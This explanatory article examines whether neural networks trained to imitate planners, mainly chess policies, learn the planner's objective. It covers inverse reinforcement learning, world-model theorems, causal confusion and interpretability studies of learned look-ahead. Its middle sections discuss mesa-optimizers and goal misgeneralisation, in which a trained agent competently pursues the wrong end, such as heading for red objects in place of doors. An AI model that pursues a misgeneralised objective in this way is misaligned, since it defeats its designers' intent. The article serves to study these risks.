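| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.24% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.88% |
| Puzzles with excluded piece combinations | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.93% |
| Game positions with too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.49% | 43.12% |
| Game positions with bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.46% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.45% | 22.73% | 88.8% |
| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

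The network had learned more about the rules than it could have by memorizing familiar positions and moves. Even on boards with up to 15 knights, nine out of ten of its moves were legal. All four of its illegal moves in the unfamiliar puzzles involved a pinned piece, which can't move because moving would expose its own king to attack. But 342 of these puzzles contained at least one pinned piece, so the network handled them correctly in most cases.

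The puzzles are also the best evidence that good play carried over to piece combinations missing from the network's training data. Each puzzle has essentially one good move at every step, so disagreeing with Stockfish usually means making a mistake. The network completely solved 58.8% of ordinary puzzles and 54.7% of those with the missing combinations.

Agreement with Stockfish is harder to interpret at the start of a game, when many moves are about equally good. The network matched Stockfish's first choice only 22.73% of the time in Chess960, but its other moves were not necessarily bad. The high figure for the top ten is not very informative either, because there are at most 20 legal first moves, and Mészáros and colleagues estimate that about 12 are realistic. A player choosing at random among those 12 would match Stockfish's first choice 8% of the time and pick one of its top ten 83%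 of the time. The network did much better than that on first choices but only slightly better on the top ten.

The network's opening moves suggest that it was partly repeating openings it had learned from standard chess. In 72% of the Chess960 positions, it started by advancing the c-pawn or the d-pawn. Stockfish did so in 28% of the positions, and its choices were much more varied. These moves are sound in many arrangements, so the pattern doesn't prove that the network ignored the shuffled pieces.

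### Full games of Chess960

Playing a whole game is a harder test because the network has to deal with the consequences of its own moves. Mészáros and colleagues entered their policy in a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, set to levels 0 to 4 out of 20. In standard chess, it scored 61% and came third of six. In Chess960, it scored 36% and came fifth, and its gap to the strongest opponent grew from 117 to 350 relative Elo points.

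The Chess960 games also began after full-strength Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides. The policy did worse even though it didn't have to play the unfamiliar opening.

On Lichess, the same policy was rated 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960, above 48.5% and 42.9% of players respectively. The ratings are close but hard to compare because they come from different groups of opponents. Its opponents were human in 14% of its standard games and 57% of its Chess960 games, and its average opponent was rated 1572 in standard chess and 2041 in Chess960. The policy also drew 41% of its standard games, and its inability to notice repeated positions may have lowered its standard rating.

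Mészáros and colleagues offer another explanation. Human players also rely on openings and patterns learned from ordinary chess, so shuffling the pieces makes both sides play worse, whereas Stockfish searches the same way wherever the pieces start. Because a rating measures strength relative to opponents, it can hide a loss of skill that the opponents share.

The results of Ruoss and colleagues fit this explanation. Their 9-million-parameter player had a blitz rating of 2054 on Lichess, but only 1539 in Chess960 against bots. The two ratings come from separate pools, so the 515-point difference does not exactly measure lost skill, but it agrees with the tournament result that a search-free policy falls well behind programs that can search.

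### New rules

Chess960 barely changes how the pieces move, so a cleaner test of new rules would keep the usual starting position and the aim of checkmate but forbid pawns from moving two squares. A planner with the new rule in its move generator would stop considering those moves, and its search would account for their absence. The cloned policy would probably keep playing them, because the board looks the same.

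Most chess programs filter a policy network's output so that only legal moves remain. If the rules changed to ban the pawn's two-square advance, this filter would stop the policy from playing it but would not change how the policy ranks the remaining moves. The policy might still defend against a two-square advance that the opponent can no longer make.

### Horde and the change of objective

In the chess variant *Horde*, White has 36 pawns and no king, while Black has the usual pieces. White still wins by checkmate, but Black has to capture every white piece to win.

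Ordinary Stockfish can't play this game because its search works towards checkmate and it has no rule that capturing the last pawn wins. Mészáros and colleagues therefore used *Fairy-Stockfish*, a version with built-in support for chess variants.

A planner can therefore adapt to a new aim only if someone can replace its objective. In a chess engine, as in AlphaZero, the objective includes both the rule for recognising a win and the method for scoring unfinished positions.

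The cloned policy has no separate objective to replace. Its input describes the board but does not specify the game, although the missing white king is a clue. Some Go programs give the network the rules and the *komi* (the points given to White for moving second) as inputs, so the policy can learn to respond to them.

In the Horde tournament, the policy made legal moves 94.74% of the time as White and 97.18% as Black, but it finished last with a score of 15%. On Lichess it was rated 1178, above only 8.4% of Horde players. Against Fairy-Stockfish, it won 31 of 250 games as White and 45 of 250 as Black, according to the table of individual results from Mészáros and colleagues. They also report 76 wins as Black, but that is the total for both colours.

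They take the policy's wins as Black to be a sign of adaptation, because it played better with the new aim than with the old one. But Black had an advantage in this tournament, winning 61% of the games that the Fairy-Stockfish versions played against each other. Comparing the policy with the weakest engine accounts for this advantage. The results against the four stronger engines, with 200 games for each colour, were as follows.

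| Player | Wins as White, usual aim | Wins as Black, new aim |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 20 | 24 |
| Weakest Fairy-Stockfish | 11 | 54 |

The policy did better than the weakest engine when the aim was still checkmate, but much worse when the aim was to capture everything. This suggests that it did not adapt well to the new objective.

Even the wins as Black are weak evidence that the policy had adapted to the new objective. Black wins Horde by capturing all of White's pieces, and capturing pieces is already useful in ordinary chess because it makes checkmate easier. A policy that had learned to take undefended pawns in ordinary chess would therefore make progress in Horde without adapting.

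### A lost aim or a lost skill?

The losses as Black don't show that the policy was still pursuing checkmate, either. It had never seen a board with 36 white pawns, and it may have been unable to judge which captures were safe. Chess960 shows that unfamiliar positions alone can make a search-free policy much weaker even when it has the right objective, so a policy that knew Horde's objective could also lose.

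Comparing the two colours does not fully explain the policy's poor results as Black. White keeps the usual aim but has an army of pawns, while Black has the usual army and a new aim, so they need different skills. The cause could be the new aim, difficulty attacking a wall of pawns, or both.

A better test would keep the positions familiar and change only the aim. A player could start from ordinary chess positions and try to lose all its pieces, as in the "give-away" version of Samuel's checkers. Researchers would first have to teach the network what a signal for the new aim means, and could then give it that signal in ordinary positions where it had only ever played to win. If it made legal, competent moves that still led towards checkmate, it would have kept its skill but failed to use the new aim.

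## Must a good imitator of a planner represent the planner's objective?

A network can imitate a planner well without representing the planner's objective if that objective never changes. If the training data pair the same situations with many different goals, the network has to respond to the goal, but it may treat the goal as just another input. Here, a network *represents* the objective if part of its computation stands for the criterion the planner uses to score outcomes, and altering that part changes the action accordingly.

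### One policy, many objectives

The simplest perfect imitator is a table that lists the planner's choice in every training situation, and it contains no objective. Someone who studies the table can't be sure what the planner's objective was either, because different objectives can lead to the same choices.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of inferring an agent's *reward function*, the rule that gives a number to each step, from its behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal and found that this set is large. If the reward depends only on the current state, every action available there earns the same immediate reward. The policy is then optimal exactly when, in each state, its action leads to next states worth at least as much on average as those that any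 other action leads to (Oh, lecture on *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

A reward of zero everywhere passes this test, since all states are then worth the same. To avoid such answers, Ng and Russell suggest picking the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from worse ones. This is a sensible way to choose, but it doesn't guarantee that the planner used that reward.

### What the probabilities add

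A planner that always takes its best action reveals only which action that is. Probabilities reveal more. Suppose the planner follows a *softmax* rule, where Q(s,a) is the total reward it expects after taking action *a* in state *s*, and λ sets how random its choices are:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/λ)

The sum runs over all actions *b*. If we divide the probability of one action by that of another, the sums cancel. Taking logarithms gives

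Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = λ log(π(a|s) / π(b|s))

If λ is known, the differences between the action values in a state can be calculated from the planner's action probabilities, but the values themselves cannot. Adding the same constant to every Q in that state multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. For example, if λ is 1 and the planner chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, their values differ by log 4, or about 1.39. The values could be 1.39 and 0, or 101.39 and 100, and the constant can be different in every state.

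Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show how much freedom this leaves in the reward. Pick any number v(s) as the worth of each state. Exactly one reward function then produces both the observed policy and those values:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

Here T(s′|s,a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and γ is the *discount factor*, which reduces the weight of later rewards. With 100 states and four actions, there are 400 rewards to find. The policy provides only 300 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so 100 values remain free, one for each state.

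A robot that moves between a hall and a charging bay shows what this freedom can hide. Let λ be 1 and γ be 0.9. Reward A results from making both places worth 0, and reward B from making the hall worth 0 and the bay worth 10. (In the theory behind the formula, the planner also earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied, and these values include it.)

| Choice | Probability | Reward A | Reward B |
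|---|---|---|---|
| In the hall, go to the bay | 0.8 | −0.22 | −9.22 |
| In the hall, stay | 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| In the bay, stay | 0.8 | −0.22 | 0.78 |
| In the bay, go to the hall | 0.2 | −1.61 | 8.39 |

Both rewards produce the same policy, but only the planner for reward B has an instrumental reason to go to the bay. Under reward A, the robot goes because the penalty for going is smaller than the penalty for staying. Under reward B, the penalty for going is much larger, and the robot goes only because of what it can gain once it is there.

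Now suppose someone locks the door to the bay, so that the robot remains in the hall whichever action it takes. A planner with reward A still tries the door 80% of the time, because trying still incurs the smaller penalty. A planner with reward B tries it about once in 2,000 choices. An imitator trained before anyone locked the door had no training data that favours either response.

Cao and colleagues observe that many inverse reinforcement learning methods in effect assume a planner that considers only immediate rewards. In this example, such a method would choose reward A. Observing the planner under different conditions works better. If two planners have the same reward but different discount factors, or face sufficiently different environments, their softmax policies together determine the reward up to an added constant. In this example, locking the door changes the environment enough.

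### Missing states and changed odds

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares how much different kinds of data leave undetermined about a reward function. Recordings of an optimal planner give almost no information about rewards in states it never visits. For example, recordings of a careful driver are compatible with nearly any ranking of crashes by how bad they are, as long as no crash is better than driving on.

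Different rewards can also produce the same behaviour when an action's outcome is random and the reward depends on that outcome. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes. Rewards of 1 and 0 average 0.5, but so do rewards of 0 and 1, or of 5 and −4, so a planner behaves the same way under all three. If the first outcome becomes certain, the action is worth 1, 0 or 5. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the probabilities of an action's outcomes change, rewards that explained the old behaviour equally well can give that action any expected reward.

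This doesn't matter to someone who only wants good actions in the old environment, because the same actions are optimal there under every candidate reward. The theorems also concern an observer trying to infer a reward, which an imitating network need not do. But they still limit what a network can learn from imitation. If two objectives fit all the training data equally well, anything that leads the network to one over the other must come from something besides the data, such as its architecture or the way training adjusts its weights.

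### When it is shorter to store a procedure

The argument for representing the goal starts by comparing how much a lookup table and a planner must store. An agent moves around a grid of N cells with fixed walls, and any cell may be the goal. The table needs N² entries, one for each pair of current cell and goal. The planner takes the goal as an input and needs a map with 4N entries, which record whether each of the four moves out of each cell is possible, plus a search procedure whose length doesn't depend on the size of the grid.

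| Cells | Answers for one goal | Answers for every goal | Entries in the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 400 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 | 40,000 |

A table of the planner's answers is smaller than the map when the goal is fixed, but far larger than the map and the planning procedure when there are many goals. A network too small to store every answer can therefore imitate the planner well only by learning a rule that works across goals, and such a rule has to use the goal.

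The imitator does not have to search, however. In a grid without walls, it can simply move closer to the goal at each step. Search may also have to examine most of the grid before the first move, whereas a table needs only one lookup. A table is therefore better when the imitator must act quickly, though a search procedure is better when memory is limited.

### Would training produce a network that searches?

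Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues apply this trade-off to trained networks in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a network a *mesa-optimizer* if it searches internally for outputs that score well on an objective it represents, and they call that objective the *mesa-objective*. They argue that if training favours short programs, it might produce a general maze solver even from a single maze, because a short search procedure can replace a long list of turns when the maze is part of the input.

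The argument is stronger when the policy must handle more varied cases. Hubinger and colleagues measure selection in bits, where one bit halves the remaining options. Suppose training can supply 1,000 bits, and using 500 of them builds a search procedure that adds 10 bits in every case it meets. With 10 kinds of case, training without search gives each kind 100 bits, while training with search gives it 50 + 10 = 60. With 100 kinds, training without search gives each kind 10 bits, while training with search gives it 5 + 10 = 15, so search does better. They call this a toy model, and it assumes that every kind of case needs a completely different policy. Chess positions have much more in common. Keeping the queen defended helps in most of them, for example, so heuristics remain competitive with search at greater levels of variety than the model suggests.

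Hubinger and colleagues also expect pressure for speed to discourage internal search, because it rewards heuristics worked out during training. Compiling a planner into one forward pass applies this pressure, since the network has the same number of layers however hard the position is. Training may also fail to reach a search procedure that would have worked, because it improves the network in small steps and a partial search procedure may be useless. On the other hand, Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible that an ordinary network would have to learn something like tree search to play chess well. Networks now play chess well in one pass, so researchers can look inside them for evidence of search.

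Even a network that does search may have the wrong objective. In an example from the same paper, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, an agent with the second objective would navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

Matthew Barnett argued in 2020 that this kind of failure doesn't require internal search. He imagined a spacecraft whose controller switches between heuristics according to the situation. If the landing pad was always red in training, the heuristics may fire the thrusters according to where the red ground is. If red ground then appears somewhere else, the craft makes a controlled landing in the wrong spot. One could reply that the controller still has the objective of landing on red, but calling it an optimizer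 helps only if that lets us predict its behavior in new conditions better than a list of its heuristics would. We could also describe a pocket calculator as maximizing the chance of showing whatever its circuits make it show, and we would learn nothing about how it works. So a compiled policy could competently pursue the wrong end even if testers find no search inside it.

In Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's *shard theory*, which extends this idea, training builds up many influences on behaviour, each triggered by situations like those in which it earned reward. A policy's aims at any moment are the combined result of these influences. Supporters accept that a complex agent may search, but deny that the search must serve one fixed objective. They point out that the compression argument applies to objectives too, since a network could store a compact rule that produces different objectives in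 different situations.

That answer shows that "the network has one simple goal" does not follow from "search is compact". It is weaker when the training data vary the goal and keep everything else the same, because the policy then cannot infer its objective from the surroundings. When the goal never varies, as in ordinary chess, the compression argument gives no reason to expect the network to represent a separate objective, and a bundle of heuristics is a serious possibility.

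### What the world-model theorems prove

Two theorems make part of the case for "yes" exact. They show that sufficiently adaptable agents must have learned how their environment works.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that observes some facts about its environment and then makes a single decision. The decision affects how well the agent does but not the environment, and the best decision depends on how the environment works. The environment can undergo a large set of changes, such as a variable being fixed at one value or shifted by a set amount. If the agent decides optimally under all these changes and their random mixtures, then in almost all such tasks its decisions are enough to identify the causal relations and probabilities of every variable that affects its success. If its decisions are slightly worse than optimal, they are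 enough to identify an approximate model, whose error grows in proportion to the shortfall when the shortfall is small.

The idea behind the proof can be illustrated with an agent deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose we know that carrying one is worthwhile when the chance of rain exceeds 50%, and we want to infer the natural chance of rain, *p*, from an optimal agent's choices. We make it rain on a randomly chosen share of days, tell the agent the share, and increase that share until the agent begins to carry the umbrella. If that happens at 37.5%, then 0.375 + 0.625*p* = 0.5, so *p* is 20%.

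But this calculation used the 50% threshold, which comes from the agent's objective. If the threshold were 60%, the same behaviour would imply a natural chance of 36%. Richens and Everitt assume the objective is known and do not consider changes to it. Their theorem also does not cover tasks in which actions change the environment, such as chess.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do allow actions to change the environment. Their agent sees the whole state of a finite environment whose rules stay fixed and in which it can get from any state to any other. It receives a goal as input, which may be a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance, where δ is its failure rate. Its choices then determine the probability P of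 any transition from one state to another to within

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition that happens half the time and a failure rate of 10%, this bound is 0.24 for goals with 11 steps and 0.07 for goals with 101.

The proof uses either-or goals. For instance, the agent can aim for a door to open on at most 30 of 100 pushes or on more than 30, and each option requires a different first action. A competent agent chooses the more likely result. By varying the threshold and seeing where the agent switches, we can estimate roughly how often the door opens.

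In a test with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, even though their agents failed completely on some goals. They also proved that when an agent is optimal only for goals it must reach with its next action, nothing useful about the probabilities can be inferred from its choices. Both theorems on goals assume that the agent sees everything relevant. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), sets out to remove that assumption.

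A world model describes what each action leads to but not which outcome to prefer, so someone who wants to win and someone who wants to lose can use the same one. Richens and colleagues compare their result with two familiar problems: planning, which derives a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning, which derives a goal from a policy and a model. Their own procedure derives a model from a policy and a goal. Because the theorem takes the goal as given, it can't be used to recover the goal from the policy. They add that the policy may contain the model's information without using it to plan.

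These results also support testing a policy separately on changes of means and changes of end. Richens and colleagues conclude from the two theorems together that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. An agent can pursue any goal in a fixed environment without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other, but it needs to know this once someone can interfere with one of them.

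### Imitating the wrong cause

An imitator can miss the planner's reasons even when its inputs contain everything the planner used. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from a camera view that includes a dashboard light, which comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict most of the driver's braking from the light, so it learns to brake when the light is on. When the network itself drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so it fails to brake for a pedestrian. With the dashboard covered, the same network learns to brake for pedestrians.

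To reproduce the effect, de Haan and colleagues trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations, for two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. One network in each pair could also see the expert's previous action. In Pong, this network predicted the expert's choices on held-out demonstrations better than the other network, but scored lower when it played. Across the tasks, networks that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to match the others or never matched them.

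They found the same pattern in Wang and colleagues' results from a realistic driving simulator. A network given the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one without it. But when it drove, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and had almost twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38). Accuracy on the expert's own journeys was therefore a poor guide to whether the network had learned what the expert was responding to.

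de Haan and colleagues fixed the problem by training one network to work with any subset of its inputs. They then found the right subset by trying different ones in the environment, or by asking the expert what to do where the versions disagreed. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, instead vary the starting state to find inputs that the network should ignore, and *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where human experts were looking.

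Learning a reward function and then planning with it does not avoid the difficulty. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes robot experiments in which reward functions learned from people's preferences relied on the wrong features even after many comparisons.

A planner is easier to query than a human expert, because a trainer can run it in almost any state. In a simulator, the trainer could switch on the brake light with an empty road ahead and record that the planner keeps driving. Expert iteration does something similar when it uses search to label positions from the apprentice's own games. A network trained only on a fixed archive of the planner's games gets no labels for states outside that archive.

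### Does distillation preserve what the teacher was aiming at?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, needed an answer to this question for his proposal, *iterated distillation and amplification*. In amplification, many copies of a fast model work together, perhaps with a person directing them, as a slower but more capable system. Distillation then trains a new fast model to imitate that system, and the cycle repeats. If each distillation slightly changed the system's aim, the changes could build up over many rounds.

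Christiano did not assume that imitation alone would preserve the aim. He was particularly concerned about rare inputs, since a student can perform well on average in training and still behave disastrously on a few of them. A student that matches its teacher on 99.99% of inputs can still depart from it 1,000 times in ten million. He proposed to search deliberately for inputs that make the student fail, to inspect its internal computation, and to prove limits on its behaviour where possible. If such checks are needed, low imitation error does not establish that the student shares the teacher's objective. Asking only that a student act acceptably, whatever it represents, is reasonable for a chess program, but it requires confidence about every input the student will meet, and a shared objective was supposed to make that confidence easier to get.

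### Which training data make the difference?

A chess policy is trained on a wide variety of positions, but the aim is always to win. The network learns about the conditions that make a move good, but it has little need to represent "win the game" as a separate quantity, because a constant aim can be built into every heuristic, such as taking undefended pieces. More positions of the same kind don't change this. An outside observer may be able to infer more about the reward from them, but a network can fit them all without storing the reward anywhere that someone could change it.

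The compression argument applies only if the same situation appears with different goals that call for different actions, and if there are too many combinations of situation and goal for the network to store. The theorem of Richens and colleagues also requires competence at goals with several steps. If a policy has to adapt when the means of reaching a goal change, the environment must vary too. The network also needs enough layers, or enough passes, to carry out the procedure it learns.

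The goal must also vary independently of everything else the network can see. Suppose a robot receives the instruction "fetch coal" only in a mine and "fetch bread" only in a kitchen. It could ignore the instructions and use its surroundings to decide what to fetch, just as the driving network relied on the brake light. A few training examples with the instruction "fetch bread" in the mine would penalize this shortcut.

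A trainer can test for memorization in the grid by withholding some pairs of cell and goal from training. A table has no entry for those pairs, while a policy that combines the goal with what it has learned about the walls can handle them like any others. Even that policy may be unable to follow a new kind of instruction, such as staying as far as possible from the marked cell.

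## Does the trained network still look ahead?

At least one trained network still looks ahead in some positions. Leela Chess Zero's policy network learned to match the visit counts of a search run by an earlier network. In difficult tactical positions, it represents moves several turns ahead and uses them to choose its next move. But it doesn't always play the move that this look-ahead supports, and most of the evidence comes from puzzles that researchers chose because look-ahead should matter in them.

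### Three ways to look inside

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied a 15-layer Leela transformer. The network keeps a separate list of numbers, called *activations*, for each of the 64 squares, and every layer updates these lists. It scores a move using the final activations of only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about later moves in the activations of the squares those moves involve.

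In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The rook's move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. If the network looks ahead, information stored on h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

*Activation patching* can test this. The researcher changes the position slightly, such as by adding a pawn, so that the winning line no longer works. The researcher then runs the network on the altered position and again on the original, this time replacing the activations of one square at one layer with those from the first run. If the right move becomes much less likely, the network's choice depended on information stored at that square and layer.

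*Ablation* removes part of the computation. Each layer of this network has 24 *attention heads*, which move information between squares. Each head computes a 64 × 64 table of weights, and each entry sets how much information moves from one square to another. A researcher can set a single entry to zero to stop a head from moving information from h4 to g6, without changing the other 4,095 entries.

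Researchers *probe* a network by training a small separate model, called a probe, to predict something from the network's activations, such as where the rook will go. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, though the network may not use it. The probe may also have learned to compute the answer itself, so researchers repeat the test on a network with random weights.

Researchers usually report patching and ablation results as a drop in the *log odds* of the right move, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability. A drop of 1.5 lowers a move's probability from 50% to 18%.

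### The square of the third move

Jenner and colleagues filtered 900,000 Lichess puzzles for ones that simple rules would not solve. They kept a puzzle only if a much weaker network gave each of the solver's moves a probability of at most 10% and Leela gave each at least 50%. The weaker network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that there was one clear line to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained. They used a similar comparison to choose the altered positions for patching. Each change had to make Leela rate the move much lower while hardly affecting the weaker network's output.

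Patching the third move's landing square at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues found an average drop of only 0.55 for the most influential square in each puzzle other than the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves. In the last layers, the first move's landing square mattered most, so information seemed to travel there from the third move's landing square.

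One attention head, L12H12, appears to carry some of this information. Setting its entry between the two squares to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 entries all at once had a much smaller effect.

Other heads link each square to those that a knight, a bishop or a rook could reach from it. In puzzles that continue past the third move, Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the piece making that move from carrying information away from the square where the piece landed. The log odds of the right first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, whereas blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. This suggests that the network uses the consequences of the third move to choose the first.

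The probe compares the activations h(y) of every square y with the activations h(1) of the first move's landing square:

score(y) = U h(y) · V h(1)

Training sets the matrices U and V, and the probe predicts that the third move will land on the square with the highest score. A second probe of the same form predicts the square the piece moves from. Accuracy peaked at 92%, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

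Patching alone would be weak evidence, because h4 could matter as part of a familiar mating pattern. The probe shows that the third move can be read from the activations, and the ablations show that information from that move's square affects the network's choice of first move. Together, these results are good evidence that the network looks ahead in these puzzles.

The evidence for look-ahead does not extend to chess in general. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original puzzles, often because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker where the two squares differed. Jenner and colleagues also say that they can't describe the network's algorithm precisely and that they followed only one line of play in each position. They don't claim that the network compares several lines, as a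 search would.

### Longer lines and alternatives

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) tested whether the same network looks further ahead. Patching the fifth move's landing square affected the choice of the first move in most types of five-move puzzle. The seventh move, the player's fourth, seems to be near the limit because a probe located it with low accuracy, though still more accurately than a probe on a random network.

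The effects depended on where the pieces landed. The fifth move's square mattered a lot when the opponent had just captured on the square of the third move and the fifth move went somewhere new. It hardly mattered when the fifth move landed on the square the opponent had just moved to. Cruz found similar differences for the third move, so the network may apply the same mechanism at different depths. But L12H12 was more important in puzzles that end in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, was more important in the others, which looks less like one general procedure. Cruz says we can't tell from these results whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

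Cruz also tested 609 puzzles with two good lines, whose first moves the network gave almost equal probability. Patching the third move's square in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. The network therefore uses information about later moves in both lines. This does not show that it compares their outcomes, because the probabilities add up to 1, so a patch that lowers the probability of one leading move tends to raise the other's.

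### Right moves that the last layers discard

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that the network solved. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025, revised 2026) looked at its failures. They used a version of the *logit lens*, which removes the contributions of later layers and converts what remains into move probabilities. This gives a playable policy at every layer. The policy from the middle layer was rated about 1030, the one from the second-to-last layer 1670, and the full network 2268.

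In many puzzles, the right move was the network's first choice at an earlier layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these *forgotten puzzles*. They collected 8,648 of them, along with 23,601 solved ones, using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues. They also required the network to find the rest of the winning line after being given the first move. About 46% of the winning lines in forgotten puzzles end in checkmate. In 87%, the player gives up material, and in 68%, the network chose a quiet move instead of the right one.

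The network still looked ahead in most of these puzzles. Patching the third move's square had an unusually large effect in 86% of those tested. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

It is harder to show that look-ahead produced the right answer in the earlier layers. Sandmann and colleagues took puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the right move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. When they cut the L12H12 entry, the move no longer ranked first in 29.9% of these puzzles. Also cutting a matching entry in a second head raised this to 44.4%, against 7.5% for a control. The researchers consider these figures lower bounds because the information can take other routes. Still, the network may have found the move from simpler cues in some of the remaining puzzles.

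### A preference for safe play

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network was passing over the right moves in favour of safer ones. They calculated how much each legal move changed Stockfish 8's hand-written scores for features such as king safety and threats. For each layer, they then averaged these changes, weighting each move by the probability that the layer gave it. The early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while the later ones gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

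They tested this explanation by *steering*, which adds a fixed vector to the activations while the network runs. They calculated which direction would most increase the preference for reducing the opponent's threats, then pushed the activations the opposite way at the second-to-last layer. The solve rate on 10,000 general puzzles rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The same setting recovered 71.7% of 8,595 forgotten puzzles that they had not used to choose it. Random directions helped much less.

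This is good evidence that a preference for safe play contributes to the errors, but weaker evidence that steering simply uncovers answers the network has already produced at an earlier layer. Among the general puzzles, steering also solved 34.4% of those that the network had not solved at any layer. Puzzle solutions are often sacrifices or checks, so a push towards aggression can help even when no earlier layer has produced the right move. With steering, the network solved 519 general puzzles that it had previously failed, but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

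The training target would not have favoured caution in these positions. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the original self-play search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the right move an average of 93.1% of its visits. The positions probably never came up in training. A likely explanation is that caution usually worked in the positions the network trained on, and the network carried it over to rare ones where it was a mistake.

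### What it costs search to recover the move

Leela normally plays with search, which can correct the policy. Sandmann and colleagues measured how much search this takes, guiding the search with move probabilities from either the final or the second-to-last layer. They measured search in *nodes*, the positions it adds to its tree.

| Search budget | Forgotten puzzles, final layer | Forgotten puzzles, second-to-last layer | Solved puzzles, second-to-last layer |
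|---|---|---|---|
| 1 node | 0.0% | 43.7% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.99% |

With one node, the engine plays the policy's first choice, so the final layer scores zero on forgotten puzzles by definition. With 8 nodes, the engine found the right move in about three quarters of these puzzles when the second-to-last layer guided it. It needed about four times as many nodes to do as well with the final layer.

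The final layer still accounts for a large part of the network's playing strength. On solved puzzles, it picks the right move without any search, while the second-to-last layer misses almost a quarter of them.

Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, but ran their causal tests on only one. They do not know how the network implements its preference for safe play, and Stockfish's scores may not match the features the network uses. The results don't show whether such overrides are common outside chess.

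### Agents that learned to plan without a search to copy

Leela's network may have learned to look ahead from the search that produced its training data, but research on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban suggests another possibility. The player must push every box onto a marked square and can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned Sokoban from reward alone, with no searching teacher and no built-in model of the game. The network runs its three layers three times before each action and carries its activations over from one action to the next, so it can keep working on a plan while it moves.

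Bush and colleagues say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They trained probes to predict, for every square, whether the agent would next push a box off it and in which direction. Probes given the network's activations did far better than probes given only the board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and in one example the network replaced a short, blocked route with a longer one. Bush and colleagues could also steer the agent by altering these internal plans.

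*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how a network with the same design builds its plans. The network's activations form grids that match the board. Some of these grids, called *path channels*, each stand for one direction, and a high value on a square means that a box there will move that way. Learned weights extend a path one square at a time. An obstacle puts a negative value on the path, and this value spreads back along the path and lets another route replace it.

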